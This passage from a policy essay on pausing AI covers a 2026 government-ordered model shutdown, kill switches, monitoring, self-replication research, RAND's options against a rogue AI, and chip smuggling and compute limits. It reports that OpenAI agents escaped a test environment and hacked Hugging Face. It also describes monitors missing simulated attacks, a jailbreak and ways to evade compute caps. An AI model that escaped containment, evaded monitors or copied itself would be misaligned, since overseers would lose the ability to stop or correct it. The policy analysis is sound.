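Amodei now gives advocates of delay an answer to Belrose's objection. He agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying AI risks on the models available was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. But he thinks that current models can already deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, and calls them an "almost endless gold mine" for safety research. If so, researchers could make good use of a pause. However, a superintelligence might differ from current models as much as they differ from those of 2023. Researchers would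 then eventually run out of things to learn from current models, and Belrose's objection would apply again.

How a pause ended would matter as much as how it began. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume it later from a worse position. Belrose predicted a sudden surge in training when a pause ended. Governments could avoid this by raising a cap in steps, but they would need to keep control of the chips throughout.

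Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a pause meant to be temporary could become permanent, and that people would then lose the enormous benefits of advanced AI. After making this argument, he co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate all work, so he now has a commercial interest in the question.

This objection applies more strongly to MIRI than to the signers of the July letter, because MIRI's halt has no fixed end and nobody can promise that researchers will ever learn to build superintelligence safely. Its supporters can reply that a permanent halt would be less bad than extinction. Suppose a halt lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points but had a one in ten chance of never ending. It would still be worthwhile unless a world without superintelligence were as bad as extinction. People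 in that world would keep the AI they already had, and later generations could decide to end the halt. Barnett could answer that many people alive now would die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured, which is a real harm even if it is not extinction.

### Who would hold the power

People on both sides are most troubled by the objection that anyone powerful enough to stop AI would also be dangerous. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work, according to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*. Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation partly because it concentrates power in the few organisations still allowed to build AI and makes everyone else depend on them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains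 that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to shut it down, according to Freedom Bunker.

That is unfair to Amodei's earlier writing. In June he worried that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of powerful AI, and he called for checks on both. He wanted to protect companies from political favouritism and to limit the power to block models to the four dangers. He also proposed a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and a right for anyone facing government action to use AI as capable as the government's. It is unclear whether a government would accept such limits on itself.

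People who want to stop AI usually reply that the race also concentrates power. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He concludes that democracies should gain the lead first and deny chips to their adversaries. A supporter of a ban would say that nobody should have such an advantage, however democratic they are now. MIRI's researchers accept that their agreement would open some routes to authoritarian rule, but think the present course carries more of that risk.

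How much power enforcement would concentrate depends largely on what the enforcers could do with the chips. A government that locked up everyone else's chips but kept training models for its own army would gain the kind of power critics fear. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would watch each other's data centres as well as everyone else's, so neither government could easily do this alone, though together they would have great power over the rest of the world. Krueger's plan to get rid of the chips would leave even less for a tyrant to seize. A slowdown like the one Amodei proposes would keep the most capable AI with a few companies and let the government decide which models they could use. It would need less surveillance than a ban but would leave more centralised power open to misuse.

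## Whether an AI model can be withdrawn or switched off

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order concerning two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The same day, the company announced that it was disabling both for every customer. This is the clearest case so far of a government switching off a frontier model. It was also fairly easy, because both models were closed. Published or stolen weights are much harder to withdraw, and a system that kept itself running would be harder still to stop.

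### The June 2026 shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a limited group of customers, as The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they lived, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic cut off everyone instead of sorting its customers by nationality, but kept its other models available. The National Law Review calls this the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

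The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the company described the method as asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that these flaws were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. It objected that so narrow a problem did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but it complied.

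By 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the company had still not heard why the government imposed the controls.

A government can therefore take a hosted model away from very many people almost at once, without searching anyone's home or office. If the first accountancy firm's chatbot had run on Fable 5, the accountants would have found an older model in its place on Monday. Some businesses had more work to do, because their own software sent requests to Fable 5 automatically.

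The episode is weaker evidence about how a government would stop a dangerous model. The weights must still have existed, because access returned within three weeks. The order as Anthropic described it applied only to foreign nationals, so American staff could presumably have kept using the models inside the company. That would be a serious gap for anyone who worries, as Amodei does, about AI helping to build its successor. Anthropic also obeyed immediately, which a developer facing ruin might not do.

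Zafar notes that the restrictions came after the Pentagon had flagged Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The flag may not have caused the restrictions, but because officials gave no reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the restrictions were a safety measure or a punishment.

### What a kill switch could reach

In September 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, told the BBC that most AI companies already have ways to shut down their systems. *Anthropic's Jack Clark* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him asking whether the law should require such a switch and whether a third party should be able to verify it. He said society "might want to eventually pass rules around" that. Some headlines went further than his words and suggested that he wanted to make "kill switches" mandatory.

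A bill in the US Congress goes further. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would cover AI companies generating at least $500 million a year, according to a news report reproduced in Office of Ted Lieu (2026). The events that would allow the Department of Homeland Security to step in include a loss of control, and unintended conduct by a model that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

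Lieu complains that officials now have no option between "do nothing" and "a shutdown felt around the world", and wants them to try restricting a model before they shut it down. The June order would probably not have met the bill's conditions, because it concerned a jailbreak that had exposed a few minor flaws.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that advanced AI runs across many computers, so no single switch can turn it off. Companies are building more limited controls instead. MuleSoft, which is owned by the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" for AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps). It can halt one request or a whole company's account, and it blocks the credentials that let an agent into other systems.

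In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed the more drastic step of making chips that stop working without valid authorisation. Such chips could stop even a stolen model. But older chips would lack the mechanism, and the countries with access to the technology would have to agree to build it into all new ones.

None of these ways of stopping a model helps until somebody notices a problem. The OpenAI agents that in July hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, got out of their test through a previously unknown flaw. They operated unchecked on the internet for four days, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). The security researcher Gary McGraw, quoted in The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026), blames a "very badly engineered" test environment and rejects the idea of runaway AI.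 Even if he is right, nobody would have had a reason to switch the agents off until someone raised the alarm.

OpenAI has since introduced an AI monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

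Anthropic's results give some reason to doubt this kind of monitoring. In a report on the risks of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the company described running 40 simulated attacks through its monitor ten times each. The monitor missed half of them all ten times and caught only eight all ten times. A monitor with an even chance of catching each attack on each try would miss a given attack all ten times only about once in a thousand, so Anthropic's monitor has blind spots that running it again would not remove. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found further weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

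The kind of outside check Clark has in mind would therefore have to cover the alarm as well as the switch. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward an amendment in May 2026 that would address the switch by letting ministers turn off data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. The exercises would show how fast an operator can respond to an alarm, but not whether the alarm would go off.

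### Weights that anyone can copy

Meta presumably earns enough to fall under Lieu and Moran's bill, but it cannot switch off the copy of Muse Spark Open on the accountants' Macs. In an interview that Office of Ted Lieu (2026) reproduces, Lieu says the bill is urgent because of what "advanced closed-weight models" are already doing, but developers can still switch those models off.

The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett. That fits on an ordinary portable hard drive and takes a little over two hours to download at one gigabit per second. Running the model costs more, but the accountants could afford it, and people who can't buy the machines may be able to rent them.

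A government would need almost perfect compliance to recall a published model. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded it, the government orders them all to delete it, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of complying. On average, ten copies would survive. The chance that no copy survived would be about 1 in 22,000. Anyone with a surviving copy could upload it again the same day.

Stolen weights may be easier to contain at first, because fewer people have them. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop a small group from passing a model on, but would find it extremely difficult to confirm that no other copies existed.

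In another respect theft is worse than publication, because a thief can take a model that is better than any open one. Epoch AI found that open models lagged six or seven months behind at cyber tasks, so they would probably have matched Fable 5 at those tasks by around the end of the year, even if the US government had kept it switched off for good. A thief who stole its weights in June would have had the same abilities months earlier.

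On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. A developer can close a resold account if it discovers one, but it can't withdraw a model that attackers have downloaded. However, the centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Defenders can apparently still block most of the harm from models that nobody can recall.

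### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

A government could go further than it did in June and order a developer to destroy a closed model's weights. Even if the developer destroyed every copy, it could not prove that it had.

Withdrawing a model is difficult partly because training produces many copies of it. Barnett explains that developers typically run many instances of the weights on different hardware and save numerous checkpoints, or snapshots of the weights, during training. A developer that saved a snapshot every six hours for eight weeks would have 224, and the last few would be almost as capable as the finished model. An inspector would have to account for every snapshot and every backup.

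An inspector also wouldn't notice anything missing if someone had made an extra copy, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Tamper-proof records of the training run would help, but Barnett warns that someone with access to the chips might still be able to extract the weights from the physical signals the hardware gives off. The developer, which is the party under suspicion, has the best access. Somebody may also have taken a copy before the inspectors arrived. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem".

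How much this matters depends on who needs convincing that a model has been withdrawn. In June, the US government wanted to cut off users, and it could check that by trying to log in. A rival state that had given up its own model in exchange would want to know that no copy remained. A country could secretly run a hidden copy on a few chips, but using it at scale, for example for AI research, would require a large data centre, which is much harder to hide. Barnett therefore thinks that if a developer trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments should at least monitor what that developer runs on its chips, even after it says it has deleted the model.

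### A system that keeps itself running

In all these cases a person decides whether to keep a copy, but a model might one day copy itself without a person deciding that it should. Researchers use the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a system's ability to obtain computing power, copy its weights to new servers and adjust when people try to shut it down. Barnett notes that some such systems might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm.

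Evaluators have mostly tested the parts of this ability separately. In 2025 researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of such tests, and found that the best models succeeded at many of the parts but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, also concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities to escape human control for good but were improving.

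In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed how AI tools could help create a new kind of worm that would adapt its hacking strategy as it spread from one device to another. Nicolas Papernot, who led the work, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "it's not just the biggest, most powerful language models" that are a security concern.

Models have become much more capable since the 2025 tests, so those results can't rule out that a current model could replicate itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed more skill than most people would have expected a year earlier. But getting out of a test is easier than surviving outside it. If an agent hacks a website while its model is still running in the developer's data centre, the agent stops as soon as the developer stops the model. To survive, it would have to move its weights to other machines that could run them, and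 then keep control of those machines.

The size of the best models makes it difficult for them to avoid being switched off by running on hijacked computers. A model of about a terabyte would not run on an ordinary laptop. A much smaller model would, but it would probably be worse at outwitting the people trying to remove it. This protection will weaken if small models keep improving or if powerful machines become more common.

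In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". A response plan cannot help with the second kind once the incident has begun, so Gruetzemacher argues that society would have to prepare beforehand by leaving fewer systems open to attack.

### RAND's study of last resorts

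If an AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity, governments might consider measures that would otherwise be unthinkable. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three of them for RAND, an American research organisation. The study covered only actions that the United States might be able to take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. It therefore left out simpler measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better if authorities knew where the AI was running.

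The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics and power grids on the ground. Each strong pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so the United States would need roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover its own mainland outside Alaska, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the pulse's strength to a tenth, so the computers in a large data centre might survive while the power grid outside failed.

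Other nuclear powers would probably see such an attack as the start of a nuclear war. It could also harm the people fighting the AI more than the AI itself. Vermeer concludes that electromagnetic pulses may not be a viable option.

The second option is to shut down the internet, so that copies of the AI could not spread further or coordinate. The internet has few central points of failure, because its designers built it to keep working when parts of it break. Vermeer considers disrupting the systems that direct traffic between networks or translate website names into numerical addresses. Either might work for a time, but disrupting the traffic systems would require control of major network companies around the world, and a capable AI might get around both kinds of disruption.

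Physically disconnecting the whole internet would take too long to be useful. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Closing the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and cutting key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but not stop it. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove every copy without the internet, while hospitals, banks and factories struggled to function.

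The third option is to fight the AI with other software. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would multiply on the same computers as the rogue AI and use up the computing power it needed. Another would hunt for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The hunter would have a clear advantage because its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But a hunter independent enough to win might also escape control. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they remain highly speculative.

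Much of the study's pessimism comes from assuming an AI that can survive without human help and work around most obstacles. Ordinary security measures might stop a less capable system, such as the worm the Toronto researchers warned about. But the study is a strong argument against relying on an emergency response to a superintelligence. Vermeer recommends that countries plan and coordinate in advance, and put the most effort into preventing such a crisis.

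### Which meanings of "it cannot be stopped" hold

In September 2026 the British government rejected calls for an emergency power to shut down AI. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). This is true of a model in an American data centre, but the government could shut down a British data centre if Parliament gave it the power Sobel proposed.

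The claim that AI cannot be stopped is true of models whose weights have been published, but not of hosted services, which a government can switch off if it has jurisdiction over the developer. The claim is also true in the narrower sense that nobody can prove a model no longer exists.

There is less evidence so far that AI itself would prevent people from switching it off. Evaluations don't show that any model can keep itself running against determined opposition, but governments have no reliable way to remove one that could. All of these difficulties begin after somebody trains a model, so a government could avoid them by acting earlier, provided it could control the chips used for training.

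## Whether limits on chips would hold

Governments can count chips, seize them and stop companies from selling them, but they cannot do any of this with a published file. A cap on training would still fail if enough chips went missing, if developers learned to train dangerous models with far fewer chips, or if they could spread one large training run over many small sites. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which provides evidence about missing chips.

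### A short supply chain

AI chip designers mostly leave manufacturing to TSMC, which prints the finest circuits with ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. TSMC then joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that is the most expensive part of the chip. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* calls this memory perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. The figures below come from that overview, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and an Epoch AI analysis of the supply chain.

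| Stage | Who dominates it |
|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, with over 66% of the AI computing power in use in late 2025 |
| Manufacturing | TSMC, with nearly all leading AI chips |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML, with all of them |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make most of it; four chip designers used over 90% of the supply by value in 2025 |
| Ownership of AI compute | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, with 71% at the end of 2025 |
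| Location of AI compute | The United States, with 72% of what the world has added since 2022; China has about 10% |

Inspectors would mainly want to know how much of this computing power is in large data centres. Barnett says the vast majority is, but gives no percentage. Ownership is a rough guide, since the five companies in the table run very large sites and their share is rising. Google alone has the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

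That puts the world's stock at about 20 million H100s, so 1 per cent would be 200,000. A government could find 99 per cent of all AI chips and still miss enough for two of the largest training runs, if one owner could gather the missing chips.

### Smuggling

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, smuggling would have supplied about 10 per cent of the computing power China gained for training that year.

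Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s. That would be about a third of China's AI compute, but only 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch made its estimate in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing on the export side, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each seemed to sell. The two results, about 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but both depend on guesswork. For example, Epoch assumed that about a quarter of smuggled chips had come to light, partly because investigators catch roughly that share of tax evasion.

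Two alleged schemes make up almost nine-tenths of the known cases. The larger involves servers from Super Micro, a Californian manufacturer. Prosecutors accuse a co-founder and two others of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of equipment to China, and one of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. According to the indictment, he helped set up dummy servers for a US inspector to look at after the real ones had gone to China.

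The other scheme involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. In November, US authorities confirmed that they were conducting a criminal investigation but had not announced any charges against the company, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. If Megaspeed turns out to have an innocent explanation, the total for known cases will fall by more than a third.

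Few people still deny that smuggling happens on a large scale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He said Nvidia had not knowingly diverted any chips and had found no proof against Megaspeed. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed a complicated supply chain in which the culprit was "our customers' customers' customer".

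Trade records also suggest that chips pass through third countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian computer company in October 2026. They accuse the owner of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

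*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, concludes that the grey market is growing faster than the system meant to contain it. The paper gives no measurements, but Epoch AI's estimates are consistent with rapid growth. Epoch's central estimate is that the computing power smugglers brought in tripled between 2024 and 2025. The legal market was growing almost as fast. According to Epoch's *AI chips*, the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Smugglers' share of the market may therefore have stayed fairly steady.

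Enforcement has also increased since then. By November 2026 US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises a new rule that requires licences for most exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The rule also covers chips for data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Epoch left chips rented abroad out of its smuggling estimate because renting them had generally been legal, but a company can train a model on a rented chip just as well as on a smuggled one.

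### What export controls test

Export controls are not much like a worldwide cap on training, because the US government has never firmly decided to keep chips from China. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* says that the Trump administration approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That is about twice Epoch's central estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 combined.

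The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, it would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China that year. IFP estimates that the ratio would fall below four if the United States allowed sales of the B30A, a chip that Nvidia hoped to sell in China.

The Chinese government has also had no reason to help enforce the export controls. Reselling restricted American chips is legal in China, and in 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors offering them in online marketplaces. Under a treaty that included China, dealers could not advertise so openly, and a buyer with 10,000 unregistered chips would have to hide them from Chinese as well as American authorities. Fewer new chips would therefore probably leak under such a treaty than under the export controls. But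 the chips that smugglers have already delivered would be a problem from the first day. Barnett points out that they may leave no formal records, so China might struggle to find them even if it wanted to.

### Whether the controls spurred Chinese innovation

Some critics think that the export controls backfired by forcing Chinese companies to manage without American chips. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that the controls are at least as likely to have stimulated Chinese innovation as to have held it back. Its main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, an efficient Chinese model whose release in January 2025 caused Nvidia's market value to fall by almost $600 billion. The argument is that DeepSeek either built the model without restricted chips, which would show that they are not essential, or obtained them illegally, which would show that the controls do not work.

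This leaves out the possibility that DeepSeek had some good chips but fewer than it wanted. Such a company will work hard on efficiency and may still achieve less than it could have with more chips. Chatham House, which shares much of the critics' view, accepts that the controls seem to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. Moonshot's suspension of new Kimi K3 subscriptions in July 2026 fits with such a limit.

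The record on Chinese hardware gives the critics less support. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its most powerful chip has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which the United States and its allies also restrict. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping the controls. Its assumptions about Huawei's production are deliberately generous, yet it projects that Huawei's output will fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. A falling share doesn't rule out rapid innovation, because Nvidia's output is growing so fast that Huawei could improve every year and its share could still fall.

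The effect on software is harder to judge, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that developers with little compute can catch up without inventing better methods, by copying what leading companies have discovered or training their models on the output of stronger ones. The controls probably did push Chinese developers towards efficiency, as people who make the drug-war argument would expect, but they also appear to have left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have had.

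### Less compute for the same ability

Better methods would weaken a cap on training even if no chips went missing. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. MIRI's treaty drafters cite a fall of two-thirds a year, which matches the low end of that range.

Researchers infer these rates from past models, using each model's release date, estimated training compute, and some measure of its ability. They can fit a curve to many models and calculate how much extra compute an old method would have needed to match a new one. Or they can choose a test score and find the model that reached it with the least compute each year. If the least compute needed was 10²⁵ FLOP one year and 10²⁴ the next, the gain was tenfold.

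The estimates differ partly because researchers measure ability in different ways. Measures based only on how well a model predicts text miss most of the benefit of post-training. Measures based on test scores include that benefit and so tend to give faster rates, although some of the gain may come from developers preparing their models for the tests. Companies also often keep their training compute secret, so researchers have to estimate it. With only a few models to compare at each score, one bad estimate or one unusually efficient model can change the result a lot.

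The compute a developer needs also depends on whether it is catching up or breaking new ground. A model that learns from a stronger model's answers can match an old score with very little compute, but somebody had to train the stronger model first. High estimates may therefore be a good guide to how fast the compute needed for today's abilities will fall, but a poor guide to how fast anyone could go beyond those abilities with few chips. After a worldwide halt, small groups could still learn from existing models, but they would have no new frontier models to copy.

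The range from 3 to 60 makes an enormous difference over a few years. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips today. The table shows how many chips of the same type would produce an equally capable model in the same time.

| Years from now | Threefold gain each year | Tenfold gain each year | Sixtyfold gain each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 10,000 | 1,700 |
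| 2 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 | 410 | 1 | 1 |

MIRI's draft leaves 16 H100s unmonitored. If the chips in the table are H100s, the run would fit on that many after about eight years at the threefold rate, or just over two years at the sixtyfold rate.

A fixed compute threshold would become outdated in the same way. A training run on 100,000 H100s for 90 days at half their top speed would use about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 800 times the 10²⁴ that MIRI would allow. At the threefold rate, a legal run could produce an equally good model six years later, and at the sixtyfold rate, about twenty months later. A government could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually machines like the ones in the accountants' office. Barnett thinks that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer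 graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

This is why MIRI's researchers want to restrict research as well as chips. If the restrictions cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the run in the table would take nearly 22 years, instead of eight, to fit on 16 chips. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research for any halt longer than a few months. But these limits depend on watching human researchers, so they would be much less effective if AI could do the research itself.

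The gains might also slow without a law against research, since a ban would deprive researchers of large clusters. The slowdown would be greater if good methods have to be tried at full scale than if researchers can discover them in small experiments.

### Training across scattered sites

Companies normally train a large model in one place, or in a few places joined by very fast connections, because the chips constantly exchange data. Distributed training reduces that traffic. In one common method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different text. After perhaps several hundred steps, the sites share the changes they have made to the weights, average them, and continue training from the updated model. An ordinary internet connection can be fast enough for this.

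In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. The run used at most 112 H100s at a time, spread across three continents. Covenant-72B followed in 2026, with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP and Covenant-72B about 5 × 10²³. Both are above the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval, and Covenant-72B is at about half of the draft's outright limit. Covenant-72B still took less than a thousandth of the computation of the 90-day run on 100,000 H100s.

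Someone could try to evade a cap by linking many clusters, each too small to need monitoring. A thousand clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $500 million. If they worked together with no loss of speed, they would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under a day, but would need about 18 months to match the larger run. A criminal gang would struggle to pay for that and keep a thousand sites secret for so long. A government might manage it. A threefold improvement in methods would cut the time to six months.

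Limits on memory would make this harder. A common way of training takes about 16 bytes per weight, so a cluster of 16 H100s, with 1,280 gigabytes of memory, could train a model of about 80 billion weights. Muse Spark Open has ten times as many weights. The sites could split a larger model, but they would then have to exchange much more data. Barnett suggests that a memory limit might be sufficient, and that internet providers could otherwise look for the traffic patterns of a distributed run. Competent evaders might disguise the traffic, which would leave detection to intelligence agencies. Leading AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish better methods for distributed training, and MIRI's draft would ban that research too.

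### What a leaky limit could still achieve

People who support limits on chips point out that most of the world's AI compute is still easy to find. An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, so 100,000 of them need about 100 megawatts, not counting cooling. Researchers at Epoch AI studied Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia from outside China, even though the site has only 7 per cent of the computing power of the largest one in the United States.

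New chips are easier to track than old ones, and they will soon provide most of the world's AI compute. If the total keeps growing at about 2.5 times a year, the chips that exist now will provide only about a sixth of it in two years, and a rule that covered only new chips would cover the rest. Old chips also become less useful for the most advanced work. Epoch found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading AI chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. But if a treaty stopped the production of better chips, the old ones would stay useful for longer.

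Even a concentrated supply chain can leak. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC made about three million chip dies (the bare processors, before packaging) for Huawei because it failed to check a Chinese customer that was acting as a front. RAND estimates that the dies have as much computing power as about a million H100s, which is more than Epoch's central estimate for all smuggling. But TSMC is one company with a few sites, so inspectors could watch it far more closely than they could watch thousands of dealers.

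The dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that inspectors need more evidence than seeing servers in place. Barnett recommends location reports, which would help provided that chips stopped working without them. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan US bill, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain where they are allowed to be. Chatham House proposes adding controls on who can use frontier models through the cloud and what users can ask the models to do, because evading several kinds of control at once is harder than evading one.

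Finally, a limit can be useful even if it doesn't last. Suppose that controls keep a secret project to 1,000 chips when it would otherwise have had 100,000. If the project can't make up the difference by running them for longer, it must wait for methods to become a hundred times more efficient. That would take about four years at the threefold rate, which is long enough to build a system for tracking new chips, but only about 13 months at the sixtyfold rate.

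## What drug prohibition achieved, and how far AI resembles drugs

The argument that a ban on AI would repeat the war on drugs assumes that the war on drugs failed. It did fail if its aim was to end drug use. But a ban can greatly reduce how much of something people buy without ending its use, and there is fairly good evidence that bans on drugs and alcohol have done so. The evidence that adding harsh enforcement to a ban reduces purchases further is much weaker.

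### How enforcement can raise dealers' revenue

*The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) gives the standard economic account. When police seize shipments and courts imprison dealers, supplying drugs costs more, because dealers have to replace what they lose, pay people to take risks and spend money on avoiding detection. In a competitive market they pass these costs on, so the price rises and users buy less.

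How much less users buy when the price rises depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases change when the price changes by 1 per cent. If purchases change by less than 1 per cent, demand is inelastic. Suppose users buy 1,000 grams of a drug at $100 a gram, and enforcement then raises the price by half, to $150.

| Elasticity | Grams bought after the price rise | Change in purchases | Dealers' revenue | Change in revenue |
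|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 816 | −18% | $122,000 | +22% |
| −1.5 | 544 | −46% | $82,000 | −18% |

(The number of grams is 1,000 times 1.5 to the power of the elasticity.)

With an elasticity of −0.5, enforcement reduces drug use, but users spend more on drugs. The average dealer is no better off, because higher costs use up the extra money, but dealers who avoid arrest make large profits and can afford to bribe officials. With an elasticity of −1.5, both drug use and spending fall.

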